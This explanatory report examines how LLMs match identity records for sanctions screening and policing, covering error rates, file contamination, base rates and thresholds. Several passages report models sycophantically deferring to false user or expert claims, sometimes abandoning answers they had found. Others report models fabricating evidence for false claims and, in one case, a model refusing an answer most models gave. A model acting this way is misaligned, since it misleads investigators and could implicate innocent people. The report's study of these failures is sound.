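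When people are anonymous, researchers cannot check a proposed identity with certainty. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right by comparing them with the transcripts. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the exercise to all 1,250 interviews in the collection and reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4 per cent, again without a list of true identities. The *AgentDoxx* team then created 822 synthetic interviews based on known people, so that they could check the agent's answers.

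### Sanctions lists

Sanctions lists provide a much larger set of labelled records. Banks have to check their customers against these lists, and the same person often appears on several of them under different spellings. The organisation OpenSanctions combines the lists into one database, and its analysts decide which records match. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) published 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. They used samples of these pairs to compare LLMs with the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using, which combines 18 measures such as the similarity of names and dates.

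They ranked the systems mainly by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows the rule-based matcher and four of the LLMs. The false match rates are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Smith and colleagues report.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False match rate |
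|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 91.8% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 29% |

In 2023 LLMs led the rule-based matcher by about two points of F1. By late 2025 the best led it by more than seven.

The last column matters most to an innocent person, and a good F1 score can hide a bad result there. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano have almost the same F1, but Nano wrongly matched 29 per cent of the non-matching pairs and Opus only 3 per cent. Their scores are close because Opus missed more true matches. F1 is even less informative when a test contains few non-matches. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025), by two staff members of Spain's central bank, tested Microsoft's Copilot on 65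 cases involving Portuguese companies. Copilot's F1 was 96.7 per cent, yet it accepted 80 per cent of the cases it should have rejected. The percentages imply that there were only five such cases and that Copilot accepted four of them.

Rules and LLMs tend to make opposite errors. The rule-based matcher joins records that belong to different people. For example, Pakistan's list of proscribed persons contains two men with the same name. The matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although their national identity numbers, home towns and fathers' names all differ.

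When the LLMs make errors, they typically treat records of the same person as belonging to different people. An LLM may fail to recognise the same name when one record is in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic. About 4 per cent of the pairs combine Latin with another script. LLMs also give too much weight to small data-entry errors, such as a date or an identity number that is off by one. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it told the models to look for contradictions. In a police force, these errors would lose leads, but they would not link an innocent person to somebody else's record.

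Spelling can also mislead an LLM in the other direction. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) tested models on 50,000 pairs of Indian names from identity checks at Dream11, a fantasy sports company. "Subham" and "Shubham" are usually two spellings of one name, while "Vipin" and "Bipin" sound alike but belong to different people. GPT-4o classified 85.4 per cent of the pairs correctly. A much smaller model that the company had trained on the structure of Indian names reached 99.0 per cent, and nearly all its matches were correct.

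### The case for LLM matching

Banks and public bodies already match records with software, so the practical choice is often between an LLM and a set of rules. If 1,000 innocent people had records that resembled a listed person's as closely as the non-matching pairs in the sanctions test, the error rates in the table imply that the rules would wrongly match about 620 of them and GPT-4o about 40. So concern for people with common names is not a good reason to keep the rules and oppose LLMs.

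The comparison puts the rules at a slight disadvantage, because OpenSanctions set a low threshold to avoid missing anyone and relied on analysts to remove the false matches. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches, but it would hardly help with the two men in Pakistan, whose score was near the maximum.

Allen and Hatfield also found that LLMs made 92 per cent fewer false matches than the best conventional text-matching method and found 11 per cent more of the true ones. The LLMs were more than 10,000 times slower, but a combined system that sent them only the uncertain cases was as accurate as the LLMs alone and took about half as long.

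LLMs have an advantage over rules because they can use the meaning of a description. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes two records for deputy councillors in the Austrian villages of Schlins and Schruns. A conventional matcher scored the pair at 0.97 because the texts are almost identical. An LLM correctly answered that they were different people, because the villages are different. OpenSanctions now has one LLM propose a decision and another look for reasons to distrust it, and a person reviews the pair if they disagree. This helps, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, as the two researchers named Kim show.

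LLMs also make mistakes that a human analyst would be unlikely to make. OpenSanctions has seen them call it unlikely that a minister of defence later became prime minister, because the jobs are so different. But no analyst could review all the plausible duplicates in the database, and OpenSanctions left most of them unexamined before it introduced LLMs.

### Why the results may not carry over to police records

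GPT-4o was right about 98.4 per cent of the pairs in the sanctions test and 85.4 per cent of the Indian names. The sanctions records often included dates, identity numbers or addresses, whereas Dream11's data had only names. Because one model's accuracy can differ this much between two sets of identity records, a police force cannot assume that either figure applies to its own files.

Police records often lack reliable identifying details. A witness may know only a first name, and a suspect may give a false date of birth. The prompt in the sanctions test instructed the models to treat missing information as normal and declare a match unless they found a conflict. This rule makes sense for banks because a missed match can bring a large fine and the pairs have already passed a similarity filter. But if the records of two different people contain only the name Daniel Reed, the rule produces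 a namesake error because there are no other details that could conflict.

The headline scores also cover companies, ships and political posts, not only people. A third of the pairs are secondary records, such as a politician's periods in office, which OpenSanctions merged automatically once it had merged the people. These secondary pairs are all true matches, so they raise every system's F1. They do not affect the false match rate, which is calculated only from pairs that don't match. Allen and Hatfield excluded individuals because their names involve so many transliterations.

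Police notes pose a further problem because they mix facts with opinion and hearsay. OpenSanctions has similar doubts about giving an LLM a bank's internal notes on its customers, which may contain insults next to financial facts and were not written as evidence of identity. If an officer has noted that a man is "the type" to steal bicycles, a model may count that remark towards a match with the bicycle account. The match would then seem to confirm the officer's suspicion, even though it was partly based on that suspicion.

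Finally, the sanctions test is about whether two records describe the same person. An investigator usually wants to know who committed a crime, and a correct match is only part of the answer. For example, the owner of the bicycle account may have lent his phone to a cousin.

### Tests on police-style records

No published test measures how often an LLM picks the right person from real police case files. Researchers have given LLMs real police text, but for tasks other than identifying people. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026), for example, models read officers' accounts of road crashes and filled in details of each crash.

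Part of this gap would be fairly easy to close. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) includes a test that searches a file of one million voters for North Carolina voters who have moved house, using only name and year of birth. Each voter's permanent number serves as the answer key. A police force could run a similar test on records already linked by fingerprints, hiding the fingerprint reference from the model and using it to mark the answers.

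Finding a culprit is harder to test, because real case files rarely include a complete account of what happened. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) dealt with this by simulating the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generating the phone, bank, number plate and official records they would leave behind. Sixteen models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, then attempted each of 32 tasks once.

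The models were good at following identifiers from one database to another. When asked which resident carried a particular phone subscription, all 16 models earned at least half marks. Working out who had left an anonymous trail of locations, a task closer to the bicycle case, was much harder. Five models named the right person, ten named a wrong one and one abstained.

In five more tasks, the models had to identify the perpetrator of a staged crime, such as a shooting or an abduction. None of the 80 attempts succeeded. The model named innocent people in 53 of them, abstained in 26, and produced no answer in one. The conditions were severe, since the records stopped between 8 and 25 minutes after the crime and the models had 20 minutes to work. Semenov and Dorofeev also kept cases where the records might not be enough to establish an answer, and they encouraged the models to abstain when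 the evidence was too weak. Real detectives would have more time and evidence, but they would also have to decide whether to name someone in the first half hour.

Some of the errors fit the stages described earlier. In one shooting, Claude Fable 5.1 searched only for phones with network activity during the gunfire. The gunman's phone had disconnected a minute before, so this filter removed him, and the model never went back to check. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 then ranked the remaining people by gun ownership, criminal record and movements after the shooting, so residents with a criminal record were more likely to come under suspicion even when nothing connected them to the crime. In the school shooting, these criteria favoured armed adults who had left the area, but the gunman was a student who died at the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol described its candidates as leads but still submitted their names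 as the answer.

The models were much better at exposing a false emergency call. The caller had reported an armed man at a house, but his phone had been nowhere near it. Fifteen of the 16 models correctly blamed the caller, and the other abstained. This ability is useful, but the task gave the models the caller's name, so they did not have to find him among 125,000 people.

The four GPT-6 models abstained on all five perpetrator tasks, where every model that gave a name was wrong. Semenov and Dorofeev suggest that these models may be better at recognising when the evidence is too weak, or may simply refuse more often, and they see signs of both. GPT-6 Luna abstained on 22 of the 32 tasks and was not especially accurate on the rest. GPT-6 Sol was highly accurate when it answered, but it declined to say where a resident lived, which most models worked out correctly.

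## How one wrong match attracts further evidence

A wrong match puts another person's record into an innocent person's file. As new statements, phone extractions and custody notes arrive, the software compares each of them with that file, which now includes the wrong record. Even if every comparison were equally reliable, the risk of a further false match would grow with the number of comparisons. If a tool with a false match rate of 2 per cent compares Daniel Reed's file with 50 unrelated records, and its errors are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of adding at least one of them.

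In practice the comparisons are not equally reliable. An LLM's answer can change with the size of the file, any errors already in it, and how the investigator asks the question.

### One record or sixteen

*Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, published in November 2026, tested the effect of cluster size using records of French companies that had won public contracts. Each record contained a version of the company's name, a city and a postcode. The official company number, which was withheld from the models, served as the answer key.

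The researchers took all 266 legal entities with at least 17 records. For each one, they showed a model one verified record and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They then repeated the question about the same new record with 2, 4, 8 and 16 verified records. Some of the new records belonged to the company, and others came from a different company with a similar name.

| Model | False match rate, 1 record | False match rate, 16 records | Recall, 1 record | Recall, 16 records |
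|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points across six openly available models. It rose by 24.0 points in Sonnet 5 and 22.0 in Haiku 5.5, which the researchers tested on 100 of the companies. Letting Sonnet 5 reason before it answered made little difference.

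The recall columns show the advantage of giving a model the whole file. With only a single record, the models missed most of the true matches, and a police force that worked this way would lose many leads. But the higher recall could mean that the longer file made the models better at telling companies apart, or only that it made them more likely to report a match.

A model can be treated as ranking the new records from best fit to worst and accepting everything above a line. Extra information could improve the ranking, moving true matches up and false ones down. It could also lower the line, which lets in more of both. Here the line dropped a long way and the ranking improved only slightly. One measure of the ranking is the chance that a random true match ranks above a random false one, which is 50 per cent for guesswork. This rose from 72 to 80 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and by 5 to 8 points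 for the other open models. The researchers then made the line stricter for the 16-record files, until false matches were as rare as they had been with one record. Only one of the six open models still found clearly more true matches than it had with one record.

The researchers explain the shift with psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that things seem more alike the more features they share. Each added record brings another town or another word in the name that an unrelated company might share. Length alone did not cause the shift, because when the researchers repeated one record 16 times, which adds text but no new features, the false match rate fell in five of the six models. Three of the models also accepted records that they would have rejected after comparing them with each of the 16 in turn. By the same logic, a police file with four addresses, three phone numbers and a dozen associates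 contains many more details that a stranger might share than a single custody record does.

The effect disappeared in a second test, on Czech and Bulgarian companies. There, one record with its full address was usually enough to identify the company without the rest of the file. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect, however. The effect seems to depend on whether a single record is strong evidence of identity.

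All of these records concerned companies, so extending the findings to people is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for police records that contain little more than a name and a town, as the French ones did, but it is much weaker for records that include a fingerprint reference or a national identity number.

### One wrong record invites the next

The same researchers tested what happens after a mistake. They took files of four verified records, replaced one with a record from a similarly named company, and asked about a second record from that other company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted this second record in 30.8 per cent of cases when the file was clean and 55.1 per cent when it contained the wrong record. Both versions of the file had four records, so size cannot explain the difference. All six open models showed the effect. Haiku 5.5's rate rose from 7.5 to 14.2 per cent, and Sonnet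 5's rose from 13.2 to 24.5 per cent when it reasoned first. (Without reasoning, Sonnet 5's rise was small enough to be chance.)

Detailed records gave no protection here. On the Czech and Bulgarian companies, Qwen2.5-32B's rate rose from 2.4 to 67.5 per cent. This makes sense, because the second wrong record does match the first, and a full address strengthens the match. Suppose Daniel Reed's file has acquired the burglary conviction of another Daniel Reed. A tenancy record from the burglar's flat now matches that conviction, and the model would be correct to link the two records, but both belong to the other man.

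A file contaminated in this way also becomes more convincing to a human reader, because the burglar's address, associates and phone number all fit his conviction. But these details all depend on the first wrong match, so they can't independently corroborate it.

Simple remedies did not work well. When told to look for signs of a different company before answering, two models made false matches at a higher rate. The researchers also tried an audit that compared each record with the file's first record again and removed any that did not match. The audit required about a quarter more model calls and did not change overall accuracy. A stricter threshold for adding records to a file, chosen using labelled examples, worked better.

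### Records that bridge two people

A system can also merge two people's files without ever comparing them directly. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three records of restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One has a phone number and address in Portland, another has a phone number and address in Seattle, and the third contains only the name. The third record contradicts neither of the others, so the matcher links it to both, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. Many systems then apply transitivity, the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The system therefore merges the Portland and Seattle restaurants, although a direct comparison of their addresses would have kept them separate.

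A stop-and-search note that gives only the name Daniel Reed could link the files of a man born in 1979 and one born in 1996 in the same way. If the files contain 20 and 30 records, merging them wrongly treats 600 pairs of records (20 × 30) as describing the same man.

These implied links can make an apparently accurate matcher very imprecise. In *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025), a small language model matched records in a large set of synthetic companies, and about 86 per cent of the matches it declared were correct. Including the links that followed by transitivity reduced precision to 0.02 per cent, because a few wrong matches had chained huge numbers of unrelated records together. With a better matcher, precision fell only from 97.7 to 87.5 per cent. A supplier that reports only pairwise precision could therefore give a very misleading impression of the files its tool produces.

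### Undoing a wrong merger

Implied links also help find the mistake, because the software can run the matcher on pairs it never compared. If the matcher rejects the pairing of Portland with Seattle, its three results contradict each other, which reveals an error even when the correct matches are unknown. A link in the chain is probably wrong, although the rejection itself may be the mistake. *TransClean* uses such contradictions to find suspicious groups, and then looks for the links that hold each group together. It sends a limited number of these links to a person or an LLM for checking and cuts others automatically.

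With the better matcher and correct answers for the links sent for checking, the method removed 78 per cent of the false matches and under 2 per cent of the true ones. With the weaker matcher, it removed 96 per cent of the false matches but also 36 per cent of the true ones. It did badly on a set of camera listings, where the matcher was poor and a small, now dated LLM checked the links. It removed 88 per cent of the true matches and only 73 per cent of the false ones.

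The system built by Pavani and colleagues can also prevent the merger. Before joining two groups, it compares up to three typical records from each, and a single contradiction blocks the join. On a set of place records, F1 was 77 per cent with plain transitivity and 97 per cent with these comparisons. On a set of five million records, plain transitivity reduced F1 from 67 per cent to almost zero, while the comparisons kept it at 67 per cent. The comparisons did not fix the results for a music catalogue on which the matcher was wrong about half the time.

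The system also requires a higher score to match records that share few details, and it can reject a match when certain fields conflict. Applying that second rule to dates of birth would keep the two Daniel Reeds' records separate. It would also split the file of a man who once gave the police a false date of birth, but that error is less harmful.

*Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (Wang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a system that treats a chain of matches as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of a link, not as proof. The system reserves its LLM queries for uncertain cases.

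All these methods rely on contradictions between records. If every record in a wrongly merged file gives only a name, there is nothing to contradict, and the methods miss the error. Splitting a file also does not undo what officers did while it was merged, such as obtaining a search warrant.

### When the investigator suggests the answer

In the test with the wrong record, the prompt falsely described all four records as verified. Investigators also give models unproven claims, such as that Reed is the suspect or that another system has matched him. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives such a claim more weight than the evidence justifies.

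Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell in every model. The most damaging wording presented the view as shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?") and cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Suggestions also had more influence on questions about particular people and things, such as biographies, than on other topics. This is a risk in police work, where a team asking about a suspect will naturally write "we think it's Reed".

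In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model that goes along with a user's claim is mostly treating it as information, not trying to please. They tested four more recent models on exam-style questions. A wrong answer attributed to an expert or a lookup tool swayed the models more than the user's own opinion did, and most models were nearly as easily swayed when the user merely reported the tool's result. The user's opinion had about the same effect whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. If so, "the database returned Daniel Reed" may sway a model more than "I suspect Daniel Reed", even when the database entry is itself a false match.

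A model that is hard to mislead about Reed may also be slow to accept a correction that clears him. In a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of those that came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27 per cent, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98 per cent.

Letting the model check the evidence for itself is not enough either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether other AI agents had completed a task, using tools to inspect the results. A false note that an expert had already decided the matter overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts the models otherwise got right. In most of these failures by two Claude models, the model found the right answer and then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of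 tasks, a false note that the agent had failed misled the models more than a false note that it had succeeded. Most of the tasks involved software, so the results are only suggestive for criminal cases. If the pattern carried over, a mistaken remark that Reed was guilty would be harder for a model to overcome than a mistaken remark that he was innocent.

Language models tend to agree more when a user announces a decision before asking about it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Adding "right?" to a statement had a less consistent effect. Compared with a neutral question, it tended to increase agreement in older models but reduced it in many newer ones.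 Cat names have no correct answer, so these results measure agreement and not error, but an officer who writes "We've charged Reed. Is the evidence strong?" announces a decision in much the same way.

### Two ways to ask about a case

A question can imply a claim. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The second question assumes the seeds are harmful. They are harmless, so the model has to reject that premise to answer correctly.

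Suppose a burglary file shows that Daniel Reed phoned the victim three weeks before the crime, that he fitted her windows that month, and that he paid for petrol with his bank card 40 miles away at the time of the burglary. An investigator could ask an LLM either of these:

- "How is Daniel Reed connected to this case?"
- "Is anyone in these records connected to the burglary? Give the evidence for and against each person, with its source. If it is too weak to name anyone, answer 'no one'."

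A natural answer to the question about Reed is that he phoned the victim, had been inside her house and knew how the windows opened. All of this is true. But the petrol receipt is missing, because it is not a connection, and the window job has become an opportunity for burglary when it is also the innocent explanation for the call. The open question asks for the receipt and allows the model to name nobody. (The file and the answer are invented for illustration.)

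The wording may also affect what the model looks for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in how models select evidence rather than how they interpret it. A model that searches the file for links to Reed might never open the receipt.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured the effect of increasingly loaded requests. They turned about 13,000 claims into five kinds of request, from a neutral question to a demand for a report with supporting evidence. Reasoning models available in late 2025 failed to challenge between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and between 37 and 70 per cent when the request was a demand. The researchers then read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12 per cent contained fabricated evidence, almost always because the user had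 asked for text arguing for the claim. "Write a summary of the evidence linking Reed to the burglary" is therefore a riskier prompt than either of the questions above.

Telling the model not to be sycophantic is an unreliable countermeasure. In one experiment in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, had more success by making the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. Their examples were debatable statements, which become neutral when rephrased as questions. "How is Reed connected?" is already a question, but it assumes a connection, so an investigator would have to remove that assumption too.

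Another remedy is to make the model consider the opposite suggestion. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave models worked examples in which they first asked what they would answer if the user had assumed the reverse. They score sycophancy by comparing how often a model gives an answer when the user pushes towards it and when the user pushes away from it:

score = log₁₀ (share giving the answer when pushed towards it ÷ share giving it when pushed away)

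A score of 0 means the push made no difference. On contested yes-or-no questions with a strongly worded push, the method reduced Claude Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02. The model had given the answer about 25 times as often when pushed towards it, but with the method it gave the answer almost equally often either way. An investigator could do something similar by hand, asking what in the file suggests that Reed was not involved.

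A neutrally worded question can still produce an unreliable answer. In Semenov and Dorofeev's staged crimes, nobody suggested a suspect, and the models still named innocent people in most attempts. An investigator can also ask the open question, dislike the answer and then ask about Reed. If the case file includes only the last answer, nobody can see that the model first named no one. Calder and colleagues similarly warn that without a complete record of the prompts, a court may ask whether a generated statement gives the witness's version of events or the police officer's.

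## Base rates, thresholds and confidence scores

The chance that a tool names the wrong person depends on its accuracy, how many people it searched, and whether the offender was among them.

### The chance that a named person is the right one

Three numbers give a first estimate. The base rate, p, is the chance that a person picked at random from the candidate pool is the offender. R is the chance that the tool flags the offender when it checks him. The false match rate, F, is the chance that it flags an innocent person.

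The tool flags a random person correctly with probability pR, because he has to be the offender and the tool has to recognise him. It flags a random person wrongly with probability (1 − p)F. Everyone it flags falls into one of these two groups, so the chance that a flagged person is the offender is:

precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this to pools that each contain one offender, with R at 90 per cent.

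| Pool | False match rate | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people | 1% | 10,000 | 0.009% |
| 1,000,000 people | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 20 people | 1% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 20 people | 0.1% | 0.02 | 98% |

In a search of a million people, a tool that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 innocent people and at most one offender. In a pool of 20, even a tool that wrongly flags one in 100 will usually flag no innocent people. For a flagged person in the larger pool to have an even chance of being the offender, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

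The same formula can be written in terms of odds, where the odds after a match are the odds before it multiplied by R ÷ F. With R at 90 per cent and F at 0.1 per cent, a match multiplies the odds by 900. In the pool of a million, odds of 1 to 999,999 become about 1 to 1,100. A second piece of evidence that was equally strong and independent of the first would multiply the odds by 900 again, bringing the chance of guilt to about 45 per cent. A second piece that only repeats the first, as the burglar's address did in the wrongly merged file, does not change the odds.

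Live facial recognition provides real values for R and F. In a statement that Sims reproduces in Security Matters magazine, the Metropolitan Police reports that at a threshold of 0.6 its system recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have and wrongly flagged 0.017 per cent of passers-by, or one in 6,000. At these rates, about 84 per cent of alerts will be right if one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, but only about 34 per cent will be if one in 10,000 is.

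The figure of 83 per cent for the pool of 20 also depends on the offender definitely being among them. If there is only an even chance of that, the figure falls to 70 per cent. The 83 per cent depends, too, on the 20 being no harder to tell apart than people in general, which is unlikely if detectives chose them because they all fit a description. In the sanctions test, GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4 per cent of the non-matching pairs, which a filter had selected for their similarity. At that rate, the figure falls from 83 per cent to 54 per cent.

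### When the right person is not in the pool

Some searches have no right answer. The bicycle seller may have no public profile, or the burglar may be unknown to the police. In such cases, any name the tool gives is wrong.

Tests often leave out accounts that have no match. In the Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues, every user had a LinkedIn page for the web agent to find, and the agent gave a wrong name for 7.4 per cent of them. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 accounts had a match. At the same rates, the agent would name about 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also gave wrong names for 7.4 per cent of the other 900 accounts, it would make another 67 errors, and precision would fall from 90 to about 47 per cent.

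This is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the agent on accounts without a match. Its error rate on those accounts could be lower, since no candidate fits well, or higher, since the correct person is not there to rank above the next-best candidate.

Lermen and colleagues did measure the effect for the system they built for closed pools. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and put 10,000 later halves in the pool. They then searched for 5,000 users who were in the pool and 5,000 who were not. Their formula separates two kinds of error:

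precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)U)

Here π is the share of searches that have a match. T is the share of those searches that produce the right name, and W is the share that produce a wrong one. U is the share of searches without a match that produce any name. After measuring T, W and U, the researchers could calculate the results for any π. They raised the threshold as needed to keep precision at 90 per cent.

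When every search had a match, embedding search followed by LLM reasoning found 47.8 per cent of the matches. When only one search in 10,000 had a match, recall was still about 9 per cent. Raising the threshold can therefore preserve precision when matches are rare, but most of the recall is lost. The web agent could not have done this because it has no adjustable threshold.

The 9 per cent figure is fragile, however. To keep precision at 90 per cent when matches are that rare, the system can name someone in at most about one in a million searches without a match. The test had only 5,000 such searches, so the threshold must have been high enough that none of them produced a name. If the true rate of false matches were one in 5,000, which the test could easily have missed, precision would be about 4 per cent. Lermen and colleagues warn that the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

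Some scores cannot support a threshold of this kind. When the researchers ranked all 10,000 users by embedding similarity alone, users with a match in the pool ranked above those without one barely more often than they would have in a random order.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or 2 per cent. This is a rough indication of how often a true match exists, though the share may be higher because a search can also fail when the photograph is poor. But a supplier's test in which everyone has a match is clearly a bad guide to police searches like these.

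### Who sets the threshold

Raising a threshold removes innocent people from the results, but also some offenders. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off for the software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a collection of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

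With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people who were present, but a search for an absent person also returns its closest candidates, all of them wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the 3,914 searches for absent people returned anyone, and the software still found 91.9 per cent of the people who were present.

At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a wrong face was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent. The same threshold can carry very different risks for different groups, and an average across groups would hide these differences. The clean result at 0.9 may not hold in practice. The police search about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the laboratory did, so more strangers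 will resemble the person in the photograph.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

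The forces' concern was reasonable, since some of the lost candidates may have been offenders, but the fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many were. If most were innocent, the higher threshold protected them and saved officers' time. To find out, the forces would have needed to record what became of each candidate. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

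The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the operational setting returns the true match in over 99 per cent of searches where one exists. Since a threshold of 0.9 missed about 8 per cent of true matches in the laboratory's test, the police presumably use a lower one. In its defence, the Home Office says that trained staff check every result, that officers must seek corroboration, and that a match counts as intelligence, not evidence. It has also bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. At around 25,000 searches a month, though, even if only 1 per cent gave wrong results, staff would have to reject a plausible stranger in up to 250 of them.

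The threshold for live facial recognition is also unsettled. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that some systems run at 0.6, although the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted that figure. Police can lower the threshold without asking a judge.

In Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study police use of AI at the University of Virginia, compare how thresholds are set in policing and medicine. A test for an infectious disease may deliberately accept more false alarms, because missing a contagious patient is worse and a doctor examines the positive cases. In medicine that choice is made openly and under regulation, whereas vendors or agencies often set police thresholds without telling the public. The comparison also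 suggests that the right threshold depends on how the result is used, since a much higher error rate is acceptable when a name leads an officer to check a date of birth than when it leads to an arrest.

Choosing a threshold well requires examples with known answers. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* found that models accept new records more readily as a file grows. In the same study, six open models sorted 2,572 easily confused company records into files. For each model, the researchers used labelled records to choose one threshold at which comparing a new record with the whole file was at least as precise as comparing it with the file's first record alone. They then tested the threshold on other records. Recall was 1.3 to 2.1 times as high as with the first record alone for five of the models, with no detectable loss of precision and no extra model calls, while the sixth model showed no gain.

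This is a good result from a few thousand labelled records, but the statistical margins are wide enough that precision may have fallen, by up to 10 percentage points for the worst model. Recall for one of the five models rose only from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent, which is still almost useless. The labelled records also came from the same collection as the test records. A police force would need labelled examples from its own files, and would have to recheck the threshold whenever the model or the records changed.

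### Whether to trust a model's confidence

Could an investigator skip this work and simply ask the model how sure it is? That would require, at the least, a well-calibrated model.

Even a confidence score that is accurate in testing depends on the base rate. Suppose a supplier tests a model on pairs of records, half of which match, and finds that pairs scored at 95 per cent do match 95 per cent of the time. The odds of a match were even before the model compared the records, and the evidence behind that score raised them to 19 to 1. A police force then uses the model on pairs of which only one in 1,000 match. If the model responds to the evidence in the same way, the same score now means odds of 19 to 999, or about a 2 per cent chance of a match. A model given only the two records cannot correct for this, because they don't show how many others the force compared to find them.

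The evidence on calibration is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence but only 0.09 at 30 per cent. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 per cent each time gives an average score of 0.1875.

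Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family, which matters if a force picks a cheap model to process many records.

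One group of questions could only be answered by guessing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models mostly gave their confidence as 25 per cent, which is the correct figure for a guess among four options. This is encouraging for questions about unsolved crimes, but the options always included the right answer, whereas an investigator's list of suspects may not include the offender.

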